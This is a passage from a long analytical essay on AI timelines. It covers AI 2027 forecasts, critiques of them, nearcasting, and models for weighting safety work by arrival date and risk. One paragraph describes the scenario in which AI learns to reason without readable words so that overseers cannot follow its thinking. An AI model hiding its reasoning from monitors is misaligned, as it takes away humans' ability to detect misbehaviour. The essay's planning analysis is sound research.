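Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra used a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that experiments and labour matter about equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. Multiplying output by two to three then takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raised the estimate to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. That is close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff had informally reported, but Cotra's assumptions are simple and she thinks the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

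Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. AI's effect on research had been well behind the scenario in August but was ahead of it by November. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one. In August he had also put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt was surprised too, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

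The group then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments worth running) put a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Nearly all these projections rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmations.

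Anthropic has also published a graph of how far AI has automated the company's research and development tasks over time. Lifland and his colleagues extended the trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Todd extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These dates could be too late, because extending the trend leaves out any further speed-up from automation, or too early, because it assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

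P-Zero Research tested research taste more directly. In the August update from AI Futures Project, Halstead cited P-Zero's preliminary results, in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose results can be checked. He took this as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too. The finding is relevant to a common reason for expecting a delay, which is that AI would learn to write code long before it learned which experiments were worth running. It is weaker evidence about research where nobody can easily tell whether an experiment was a good choice.

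Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research, but only moderate evidence that AI would then improve itself faster and faster. He argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't prevented the first doubling of research speed, but could still hold back the next. Planners therefore need separate probabilities for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and for superintelligence in 2027.

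### How far to trust the models

Some critics have long thought that the AI 2027 team's calculations couldn't support any particular year. The original models, in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One model extended METR's time-horizon trend. In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the models, objecting especially to a version of the trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

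This assumption does a lot of work. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10T(1 - 0.9^n),$$

which never exceeds $10T$, however large $n$ is. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months. An AI that needs ten doublings to become a superhuman coder gets there in 33 months. An AI that starts with a time horizon a million times shorter needs thirty doublings, and gets there in 48. A model in which the starting point makes so little difference will give an early date almost whatever the data show about present ability.

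Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor communication. They said they would fix most of these, and they paid a $500 bounty for the work. But they didn't think the criticisms overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended publishing a model with that level of polish.

Both sides were partly right. The criticism of the method has held up well. In August 2026 the group itself wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree strongly about how much the trend speeds up. The claim about 2027 was only that it was a serious possibility, which can mean a 15% or 20% chance, and that claim looks better now than it did then. This doesn't vindicate the model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland didn't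 trust that output and used 2030 as his own median. In August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate, but three months later he expected AI to take over research itself in 2027.

### When institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even fast progress in AI might change society slowly. In their view, a new technology can spread only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it, so AI's largest economic and social effects would take decades. They were also sceptical that AI would suddenly become superintelligent.

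Impressive results on some tasks can also make AI look closer to replacing people than it is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, though its author had expected it to be about four times longer. It also estimates that the time horizon on typical work inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The forecasters Todd scored did mostly predict correctly that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

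How much this should reassure a planner depends on the milestone. Slow institutions are a very good reason to expect a later date for AI doing most remote work, because millions of employers first have to reorganise, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade their customers. They are a weaker reason to expect a delay in automating AI research, because an AI company needs the agreement of far fewer people to automate its own research and already owns the computers.

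## Is a near date simpler to plan for, and what realism is lost further out?

A planner who thinks 2027 is likely enough to prepare for still has to work out what the world will be like then. This is fairly easy if transformative AI arrives soon, because the companies building it, their techniques, the people in power and the laws will be much like today's. The planner can name them, so the plan can be specific and other people can check it. Someone planning for 2045 would have to guess nearly all of these details.

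### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had trouble deciding what would help. Many actions that would do good on one theory of how AI will develop would do harm on another. For example, helping a careful company go faster may make sense if the main danger is a reckless rival developing advanced AI first, but it probably doesn't if the main danger is AI that nobody can control.

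Karnofsky found it hard to choose between such theories when transformative AI might be decades away, so he proposed starting with an easier case, in which it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. He called this nearcasting, after "nowcasting", the practice of estimating who would win an election if people voted today. His assumption was about the state of the world rather than the date, so it could still hold if transformative AI arrived in 15 years and not much else had changed, but it is most likely to hold if transformative AI arrives soon.

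His own nearcast is about an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models much as companies did in 2022, by rewarding them when people approve of what they do, and still can't tell much about what goes on inside them. AI has plenty of commercial uses but hasn't yet caused explosive economic growth. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without worrying that a competitor will release a more dangerous one in the meantime.

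Karnofsky chose a set-up in which one company has one very powerful system and must decide whether to use it, largely because this is easy to picture. He thought it would be harder to start with a world in which a company is deciding, for the twentieth time that year, whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system.

If the world still looks ordinary a year before transformative AI, it has to change extraordinarily fast during that year. Karnofsky expected the real transition to be slower, and called this a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. The method itself creates this problem, because AI that close to transforming the world would probably have started changing it already.

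Karnofsky also expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" with hindsight. His assumption about delay already looks generous beside *AI 2027*, published less than three years later, in which the leading American company is only two months ahead of China when it has to decide whether to stop. Both started from the present world, but they made very different assumptions about how long a company could wait. A near date doesn't help much with that question, because nobody can look up the answer.

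Ryan Greenblatt thinks it's easier to aim work at a world where less has changed, and that working on short timelines also lets people think in "near mode", meaning about practical particulars instead of abstractions. A researcher who expects AI in 18 months might ask which tests a company could run by then, while one who expects it in 20 years might ask what an ideal regulator would look like. Greenblatt expects near mode to protect people from some biases. That's plausible, but he gave no evidence, and vivid thinking causes a bias of its own.

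### Why a specific plan is easier to check

The AI 2027 team asks people with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes things better. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives several examples of ideas that run into problems once someone asks what happens next. Many American strategies amount to building AGI before China does. The writer Gwern asked what the United States would then do with a year's lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth. Anyone writing out that year month by month would have to choose, because "win the race" doesn't specify what to do afterwards.

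The group found a gap in its own plan this way. In its next scenario, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. While drafting it, the writers realised that a reliable agreement would need ways of checking for cheating, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed what they recommend governments do now.

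The detail, rather than the early date, exposed the problem. A near date helps mainly because it makes details easier to get. A planner can find out what inspection equipment exists today, but can only guess what will exist in 2035.

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the 2025 part of their scenario early in 2026 because they had included figures for that year. People could check a scenario that ends in 2040 against events just as soon if its writers gave figures for the first few years. This would show whether the early steps were right, but it would tell them less about the ending than it does when the ending is two years away.

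### 2028 and 2035

Toby Ord's March 2026 Forethought essay compares a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 with one in which it arrives in 2035, and shows how quickly planners lose the details they can take from the present. Ord expects that in 2028 the United States would probably have the same president as now, and that the main companies and technologies would be the same too. If transformative AI came that soon, he would bet on something like the AI 2027 story, in which a company recklessly sets AI to improving itself.

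By 2035 the president would be someone chosen two elections from now. AI's core techniques could be quite different, since nine years before Ord was writing nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The leading companies could also be different, perhaps because an investment bubble had burst and ruined those that had borrowed or spent too much.

China would have had 13 years to build up its own chip industry in response to American export controls, and might be ahead. It might also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment could be above 10% because of AI, and public feeling might be strong enough to allow laws that would have no chance today. Ord pointed out that the previous nine years had included a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, so the next nine could easily bring equally large surprises.

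In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives predictability as one reason to work on early dates. If AGI arrives only after a long slump in AI, and by some method other than today's language models, it's less clear what to do about it now.

Some of these changes are much easier to plan for than others. The current president's term ends in January 2029, so a planner knows the date even without knowing who comes next. People can measure the trend in China's chipmaking progress. An invasion of Taiwan might come in any year or never. A plan for 2035 can therefore include some facts with reasonable confidence, but Ord advises being less keen on approaches that depend on the particulars of today's world.

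### How fast the facts expire

Suppose a plan depends on six background facts, such as who is president, which company leads, and whether Taiwan is at peace. Suppose also that each has a 90% chance of staying true through any given year, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all six are still true after $t$ years is

$$(0.9^t)^6 = 0.9^{6t}.$$

The chance that such a plan still has all its facts right is 53% after one year, 28% after two and 0.3% after nine. Out of 1,000 such plans written in 2026, about 280 would still have all their facts right in 2028, and about three would in 2035.

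This overstates the loss, because the facts aren't independent. An invasion of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of chips, and would probably also change which company leads and what voters want from their government. When one event can change several facts at once, all six are more likely to still hold, even if each is as likely to change as before. The table shows the effect if about half of the yearly risk to each fact comes from a shock that overturns all six, and if all of it does.

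| Source of the risk | All six facts true after two years | All six facts true after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each fact | 28% | 0.3% |
| About half shared | 47% | 3% |
| Entirely shared | 81% | 39% |

On average, just under five facts still hold after two years and just over two after nine, whichever row is right. Shared risk makes it more likely that all of a plan's facts still hold, but also more likely that none do.

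A plan can also still work after one of the facts behind it changes. If it says that inspectors should visit the leading AI company, it doesn't matter much if a different company has since taken the lead. Karnofsky and the AI 2027 team both used invented companies and took more general facts from the real world, such as how companies train their models or how well they guard them. But a detailed scenario depends on far more than six facts.

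Two years is long enough for a background assumption to fail. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the main predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essays, which helped make 2027 a familiar date. Three were on track, two were open and two were too early to judge. The one clear failure was his expectation that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade away. This matters for his argument about competition between countries, because a lead is worth less if rivals can download something nearly as good.

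### Convenience isn't evidence

Being easier to plan for doesn't make 2027 a likelier date for AI to arrive. A couple whose baby is due in March can find out which midwives are on duty tonight and how icy the roads are, which they can't do yet for a night in March. Knowing this doesn't make the baby any likelier to come tonight.

Karnofsky used a nearcast, which assumes that transformative AI arrives soon and through techniques like today's, as a starting point. He planned to work out what Magma, a hypothetical AI company, should do, and then ask how the answer would change if transformative AI took longer or came from other techniques. The near date doesn't have to be the most likely one for this to be useful. He also hoped that people would make new nearcasts as the world changed and compare the conclusions, which might teach them more than endlessly refining one plan for 30 years ahead.

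The danger is that people plan for the fast scenarios first and never get round to the slower ones. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that AI could plausibly take a long time to get from automating coding to superintelligence, but that these slower scenarios are sometimes harder to analyse and feel less pressing because people could deal with them later. His median forecast for that step was two years, but he gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. Planners have a good reason to leave the slower scenarios for later if none of the necessary work has to start now, but difficulty of analysis is a poor reason to neglect them.

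Planning for an early date may also achieve more per hour, because the planner understands that world better than a later one they would have to imagine. That would be a reason to give the early date extra attention, but not to think it more probable.

### What a near date leaves out

An early date can also make a story less realistic, because everything has to happen so quickly. In *AI 2027*, the theft of the American model comes in February 2027 and the leak to the newspaper in October. In between, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks and the company announces AGI. The government requires everyone working on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months, and most of them do, although the process often takes many months.

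The near date keeps the companies and governments recognisable, but they have to do several years' work in one year. This cuts short some reactions that could change the outcome. In the story, for instance, legislators send out subpoenas after the leak but hardly have time to pass a law. Wars and other shocks are also easy to omit, partly because writers who choose the most likely next step each time will usually leave them out.

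It's sometimes reasonable to leave a shock out of a scenario. Max Harms, who found the story too smooth, at first thought trouble around Taiwan would have slowed AI by September 2027. Greenblatt pointed out that interrupting chip production wouldn't slow AI straight away, and Harms agreed. Companies would still have the chips already in their data centres. A war that would transform a plan for 2030 might therefore make little difference to AI progress in its first few months, though it would surely affect what governments did about AI.

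Political predictions become guesswork especially early. When the AI Futures Project announced its 2040 scenario, one reader commented that the plan depends on American leaders accepting by 2028 that AI policy and competition with China are inseparable. The reader thought most politicians saw them as separate, and also asked why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies. The doubtful assumption is set in 2028, only two years after publication, so an earlier end date wouldn't have avoided it.

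Technology can also change too fast for a near date to help. In the AI 2027 story, the company discovers in March 2027 how to let its AI reason without writing its thoughts in words, so people can no longer follow its thinking by reading its notes. The team acknowledged that if AIs still reasoned mostly in readable English when they automated research, misbehaviour would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more optimistic. The story therefore depends heavily on one technical guess about events less than two years ahead.

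The AI 2027 team described its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, partly because it was nearer and partly because it extended existing trends. From 2027, AI in the scenario speeds up AI research enough to change those trends. Once the AIs are better than the best people at most things, the team has to guess what strategy the AIs would follow, which it compared to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The team called the whole project "an impossible task" but thought it worth attempting, just as armies find it worth rehearsing a war over Taiwan.

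Scenarios become less realistic as the AI in them grows more capable, as well as when they are set further in the future. The months after AI overtakes people would be hard to describe even if they began tomorrow. Moving the date from 2035 to 2027 lets a planner describe the world just before that point much better, but what comes after it hardly any better. A near date can therefore help a good deal in planning what companies should do beforehand, but very little in planning how to live alongside superintelligence.

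### Why a detailed story feels likelier

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

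The average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. But the two events together can't be likelier than the suspension, because the suspension happens whenever both do. Judging a combination likelier than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 Canadian students. One group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. Another put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. They thought this happened because people more naturally ask how likely the flood would be if there were an earthquake, and this higher probability then raises their estimate of the chance that both happen.

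Different people saw the two versions, so nobody in these experiments contradicted themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this rules out one innocent explanation, that people compared the two statements and took the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. Another possible explanation is that the forecasters who read about Poland had noticed a way for relations to break down that the others hadn't thought of. If so, their higher figure might have been the better estimate of a suspension, and the lower one the mistake.

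Someone who had never thought of AI speeding up AI research might read *AI 2027* and quite reasonably decide that superintelligence is more likely to arrive early than they had thought. But suppose this reader gives superintelligence by the end of 2027 a 10% chance, and also feels that the whole story is about 20% likely to come true. Those figures can't both be right, because the story includes superintelligence by that date. The reader has to raise the first or lower the second, and should almost certainly lower the second a long way, since the story also includes details such as a stolen model and a leak to a newspaper.

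Tversky and Kahneman also found that counting makes the mistake easier to avoid. The reader could imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Only some of that handful will include a theft in February, and fewer still will also include the leak in October.

Detail can mislead scenario writers too. AI Futures Project warned that people who have described one future in great detail find it easier to imagine than futures they haven't written about, and so may overestimate its chances. They can also become more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped. Near mode probably makes both problems worse, because a closer, more familiar world is easier to fill with convincing detail.

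### What the detail is worth

Lifland thinks the detail was worth the loss in probability. He told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, because a specific guess can be useful even when it's probably wrong. For example, the team listed possible goals for the AIs in the story, chose one, and gave it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but it would have given readers less to disagree with and made it harder to see which work to do first.

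The writers also learned which part of the problem was hardest by trying to fill in the details. They spent a while attempting a happy ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a pause of two or three months, but couldn't find a version that seemed realistic because the political conditions it needed were so hard to arrange. Such an ending may still exist. An outline saying only that the company slows down and fixes its AI would have hidden the difficulty.

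The team also hoped that other people would write rival scenarios, but Lifland said he was disappointed by how few good ones there were. That leaves readers with one vivid future and little to compare it with, which is when its details are most likely to mislead them.

It would help to give details only where there is some basis for them. The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise its 2040 scenario, and the consultant recommended removing every date after the agreement between the United States and China. The group kept the dates, although the consultant argued that the pace after the agreement would depend on things that are very hard to predict, such as how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for.

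A planner can also write the near scenario in full and then change one fact at a time. The group suggests asking, for example, what would happen if AI took longer and China had time to build its own supply of chips. A plan that relies on America's advantage in chips might work in 2028 and fail in 2035, and the planner can learn this without describing the rest of 2035.

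## Why might an early date deserve more weight than its probability?

Suppose a safety researcher has a year to spend on one of two projects. The first would help only if transformative AI arrives around 2028, which she thinks is 25% likely. The second would help only if it arrives around 2035, which she thinks is 50% likely. Probability alone favors the second project, but she expects the first to help more if AI arrives when it assumes. She knows roughly which companies would build AI in 2028 and how, so she reckons that a year's work would lower the chance of catastrophe by three in a million if AI arrives then. Work for 2035 would be more likely to miss its target, and she expects it to lower the chance by only one in a million if AI arrives that year.

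The early project's expected benefit is $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$ in a million, and the later project's is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ in a million. The early project is the better choice, even though it has a 75% chance of being useless.

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date, leaving aside how likely that date is. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor use the word this way in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), where they dispute the claim that early dates generally have more leverage.

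### The weighting rule

Write $p_t$ for the probability that AI arrives at date $t$, and $L_t$ for the leverage of work aimed at that date. An hour of such work has an expected benefit of $p_t L_t$. Dividing by the total for all dates gives weights that add up to one:

$$w_t = \frac{p_t L_t}{\sum_s p_s L_s}.$$

The researcher gives 2028 a weight of 60% and 2035 a weight of 40%, though she still thinks 2035 is twice as likely. These weights aren't forecasts, so she shouldn't quote them to anyone who asks when AI will arrive.

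Most real projects help somewhat at several dates. If $e_t$ is how well a project works when AI arrives at date $t$, its expected benefit is proportional to $\sum_t w_t e_t$. Suppose the researcher thinks of a third project, which would work half as well as the first in 2028 and just as well as the second in 2035. It scores $0.5 \times 60\% + 40\% = 70\%$, more than either specialised project. So even when an early date has the most weight, the project designed for it isn't always the best choice.

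Using the weights to divide up a whole field's effort takes a further assumption. If every hour did as much good as the one before, the field should spend all its time on 2028, because 0.75 is more than 0.5 however many hours people have already worked. A 60–40 split is best only if returns diminish in a particular way. Let $x_t$ be the effort aimed at date $t$, and suppose the benefit grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of effort does the same amount of good. The field then wants to maximise

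$$\sum_t p_t L_t \ln x_t$$

for a fixed total effort. At the best split, moving an hour from one date to another gains nothing, so $p_t L_t / x_t$ must be the same for every date. That makes $x_t$ proportional to $p_t L_t$, which is the weighting rule. (The leverage figures here have to leave out how crowded each date is, because the logarithm already allows for that.)

If returns diminish more slowly, the best split is more uneven. For example, if the benefit grows as the square root of effort, $x_t$ is proportional to the square of $p_t L_t$, and 2028 gets 69% of the effort instead of 60%.

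A newcomer to the field faces a different decision. Suppose the field puts 80% of its effort into 2028 and the rest into 2035, when the best split is 60/40. With logarithmic returns, an hour of the newcomer's work is worth $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ on 2028 and $0.4/0.2 = 2$ on 2035, in the same units. The newcomer should work on 2035, even though 2028 has the greater weight.

### From timing the work to timing the risk

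This way of thinking began with the question of when to do safety work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord compared the value of an hour's work now with that of an hour's work decades later. (An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) His model was a list of competing effects, without equations.

The main effect in favour of waiting was what Ord called nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might later find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She would have made a better choice of what to work on if she had waited.

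Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Correcting a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and a university degree is more useful to someone with a long career ahead. An hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence because each step builds on the last, though Ord was least certain how much this mattered.

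Ord thought it quite plausible that specialist research done straight away was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. A recent survey of experts had given 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers. That put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away, so Ord recommended building up the field for a decade and doing more of the specialist research after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract academics to the subject.

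That advice assumes we have decades left, and it is nearly the opposite of what people with short timelines now recommend. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt asked what changes when nobody knows how much time is left. He pointed out that plenty of people will be around to work on a risk that arrives late, but only those already working can do anything about one that arrives soon.

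Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two problems. In the "soon" problem, $S$, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (by 2035). In the "later" problem, $L$, it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Nobody knew how hard it would be to make AI safe in either case, so he assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work done.

Suppose, for example, that a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same 25 points but takes ten times as much work, so each researcher-year adds a tenth as much on average. The value of an extra researcher-year is proportional to one divided by the total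 already spent.

This gives the ratio between the value of an extra hour on the soon problem and on the later one:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of facing the problem, $n$ is how well people can aim their work at it today, and $r$ is the total work it will have received by the time anyone needs a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so

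$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 \approx 3.3.$$

They thought AI was about four and a half times less likely to come soon than later, but they estimated that an hour's work for the early case was still about three times as valuable. The last two factors together are the leverage, which makes an hour's work for the early case worth 15 times as much before accounting for probability. Most of that leverage comes from how little work the problem would get if AI came soon.

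Uncertainty about how much work other people will do raises the figure further. Suppose the soon problem will receive either 50 or 150 researcher-years, with equal probability. The average is 100, but an extra year does so much more good if the total is 50 that its expected value is the same as if the total were certain to be 75. Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted people to estimate the average of $1/r$, not one divided by the average of $r$.

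The calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later. He doubted that, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, that attention to each problem grows exponentially and feeds on itself. Someone who adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem then leaves the total 1% higher for good. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so all that matters besides probability is which problem is cheaper to enlarge by 1%. The researchers' median guess was that the later problem had so far received three times as much work as the soon one. The ratio becomes

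$$0.22 \times 3 = 0.66,$$

which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He tentatively favoured doing more for the early case, but was more confident that neither case was worth hundreds or thousands of times more than the other. An unusually good opportunity in one case would therefore often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

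Cotton-Barratt's inputs were very rough. He had eight estimates of the probability ratio, ranging from 0.17 to 1.7, and only five of each of the other inputs. Estimates of how much more work the later problem would get ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. The first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and about 150 with all the highest. Any one person may not have held either combination of views, but he noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer.

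He also warned that the result depended heavily on the logarithm. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort instead, ten times as much competition would make an hour only about 3.2 times less valuable. The ratio would then be $0.22 \times 1.5 \times 3.2$, or about 1, and the advantage of early work would disappear.

The probability ratio has changed more since 2015 than anything else in the calculation. The researchers' median ratio of 0.22 meant that if AI came within 70 years, it had an 18% chance of coming by 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues now think AI is much more likely than not to come by then, at least if nobody slows it down. If they're right, people in 2015 had more reason to prepare for the early case than the model suggested.

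Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would get the balance right without calculating it. They might do too much for the early case because they like problems that are close and concrete. But they also hate looking foolish. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, a person who prepares for it will seem to have wasted their time in 99 cases out of 100, and in those cases the chance will look in hindsight as if it had been zero. He thought the fear of looking foolish was probably the stronger effect, so early dates would get too little work.

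### Few helpers and a clearer target

Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI safety should focus on short timelines, partly because he considers them likely enough and partly because he expects effort to matter more in them. One of his reasons is that if AI takes longer to arrive, more people, including world leaders, will work on the problem, and the work already under way will have had time to produce results. Delaney adds that the few people who take a near-term arrival seriously have unusual influence because most of the world doesn't yet.

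An early date can get too little preparation even if the field stays the same size. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or in eight, and the field splits its time evenly between the two dates for the first four years. If AI arrives in four years, the field will have spent the equivalent of two years preparing for that date. If it arrives in eight, the field will have spent six, two from the first four years and all of the next four. To prepare equally for both dates, the field would have to spend all of the first four years on the early one.

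The general version is simple if returns are logarithmic and work for one date is useless for the other. When the early date has probability $p$, the best share of present effort to give it is

$$p \times \frac{\text{years until the late date}}{\text{years until the early date}},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. An early date with a 20% chance should therefore get 40% of the work if the late date is twice as far away, and all of it if the late date is five times as far away. If the field is growing, the early share should be larger still, because the late date will get even more work in the years that follow. The formula does ignore tasks that take eight years from start to finish, which nobody can leave until the early date has passed.

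Greenblatt's second reason is that less will have changed by an early date, so people can aim their work more precisely. He also counts near mode, the habit of thinking in practical details, as an advantage of working on short timelines.

The FHI researchers thought better aim mattered much less than neglect. Their median estimate was that better aim made work on the soon problem 1.5 times as useful, while neglect made it 10 times as useful. One of the five thought work on the soon problem was the worse aimed. Ord's guess that specific research might lose nine-tenths of its value when done decades too early implies a much bigger effect. But he was comparing work done now with work done near the deadline, while the FHI researchers were comparing two problems that people would work on now. AI safety researchers in 2015 had no transformer-based chatbots to study, so even the soon problem was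 hard to aim at. Today's researchers can experiment on systems that may be direct ancestors of the dangerous ones, so better aim is probably a stronger reason now than it was then.

### How much of the danger comes early

Greenblatt also argues that AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon, and that most kinds of work do more good where there is more danger to remove. He says this depends on his own views about the level of risk.

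Here is an illustration with invented figures:

| | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives then | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of both | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Share of all catastrophe | 56% | 33% | 11% |

The overall chance of catastrophe is 18%, and more than half of that comes from an early arrival, which has only a 20% chance of happening. Somebody who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe might therefore spend most of their time on an early arrival, even though they think it's unlikely.

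Delaney calls this the firefighting argument. He says that if someone thinks the overall risk is fairly low, much of that risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually soon. Half of all catastrophes might then come from arrivals before the 20th percentile date. The figures in the table give a similar result, the 18th percentile, if the risk is constant within the early period.

The argument depends on the risk falling steeply the later AGI arrives, and not everyone who worries about early AI thinks it does. In a public poll some years ago, Greenblatt put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 53% if AGI came between 2025 and 2030, 41% if it came in the 2030s and 30% if it came between 2040 and 2060. Eli Lifland's answers were 60%, 55% and 50%. With the same 20%, 40% and 40% chances of arrival, the early period would account for 27% of the total risk of catastrophe on Greenblatt's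 figures and 22% on Lifland's. Both shares are above the period's 20% chance of arrival but far below 56%.

The 56% is the right weight only if an hour's work removes the same fraction of the risk at every date. That assumption could easily be wrong, because a field with 18 months left may not be able to remove much of a 50% risk.

Another common assumption is that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. Extra work then makes the most difference when success and failure are about equally likely, and very little when either is almost certain. If the risk is $q$, the effect of a little more work is proportional to $q(1-q)$. Under this assumption, with the risks in the table, the early date's weight falls from 56% to about 42%, which is still twice its probability.

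For a pessimist, the same curve gives later dates more weight. Suppose the risk is 95% in the early case, 80% in the middle case and 50% in the late case. The early case gets only about 5% of the weight because it is nearly hopeless, while the late case gets 58% because extra effort could still change the outcome. Delaney lists this among the reasons to work on longer timelines and calls it "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for relying on the cards that could still win the hand. So two people who agree about when AI will arrive may reasonably plan for different decades if one thinks it is riskier than the other does.

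Delaney finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger overall, and suggests that people should perhaps focus on their 30th percentile date. He calls this very simplistic, and says that in theory people should consider the effect of their actions at every date. He doesn't say how much more early dates should count, but we can calculate a figure that fits his suggestion. Suppose effort counts $m$ times as much for dates before the 30th percentile as for later ones, and a planner chooses the date that splits the weighted probability in half. Then $0.3m = 0.7$, so $m$ is about 2.3.

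### When the important decisions come

An AI timeline is hard to use until somebody says what it forecasts. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), proposes that people plan around the dates when the most important decisions about AI will be made, whatever AI can do at the time.

Companies and governments have probably made some of those decisions already. They will make others just before or after somebody builds AI that could threaten human survival. If people survive that, they will still have to decide what to use the technology for. Some work that pays off after transformative AI arrives will therefore still matter, so the arrival date isn't quite a deadline.

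The essay's figures come from a conversation with Greenblatt. He thought the important decisions would come noticeably later than the full automation of AI research, and he placed only 15% of their importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036.

The next step is to multiply each period's share by the leverage of work in it. The essay uses a multiplier of 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 after that:

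| Period | Share of importance | Multiplier | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
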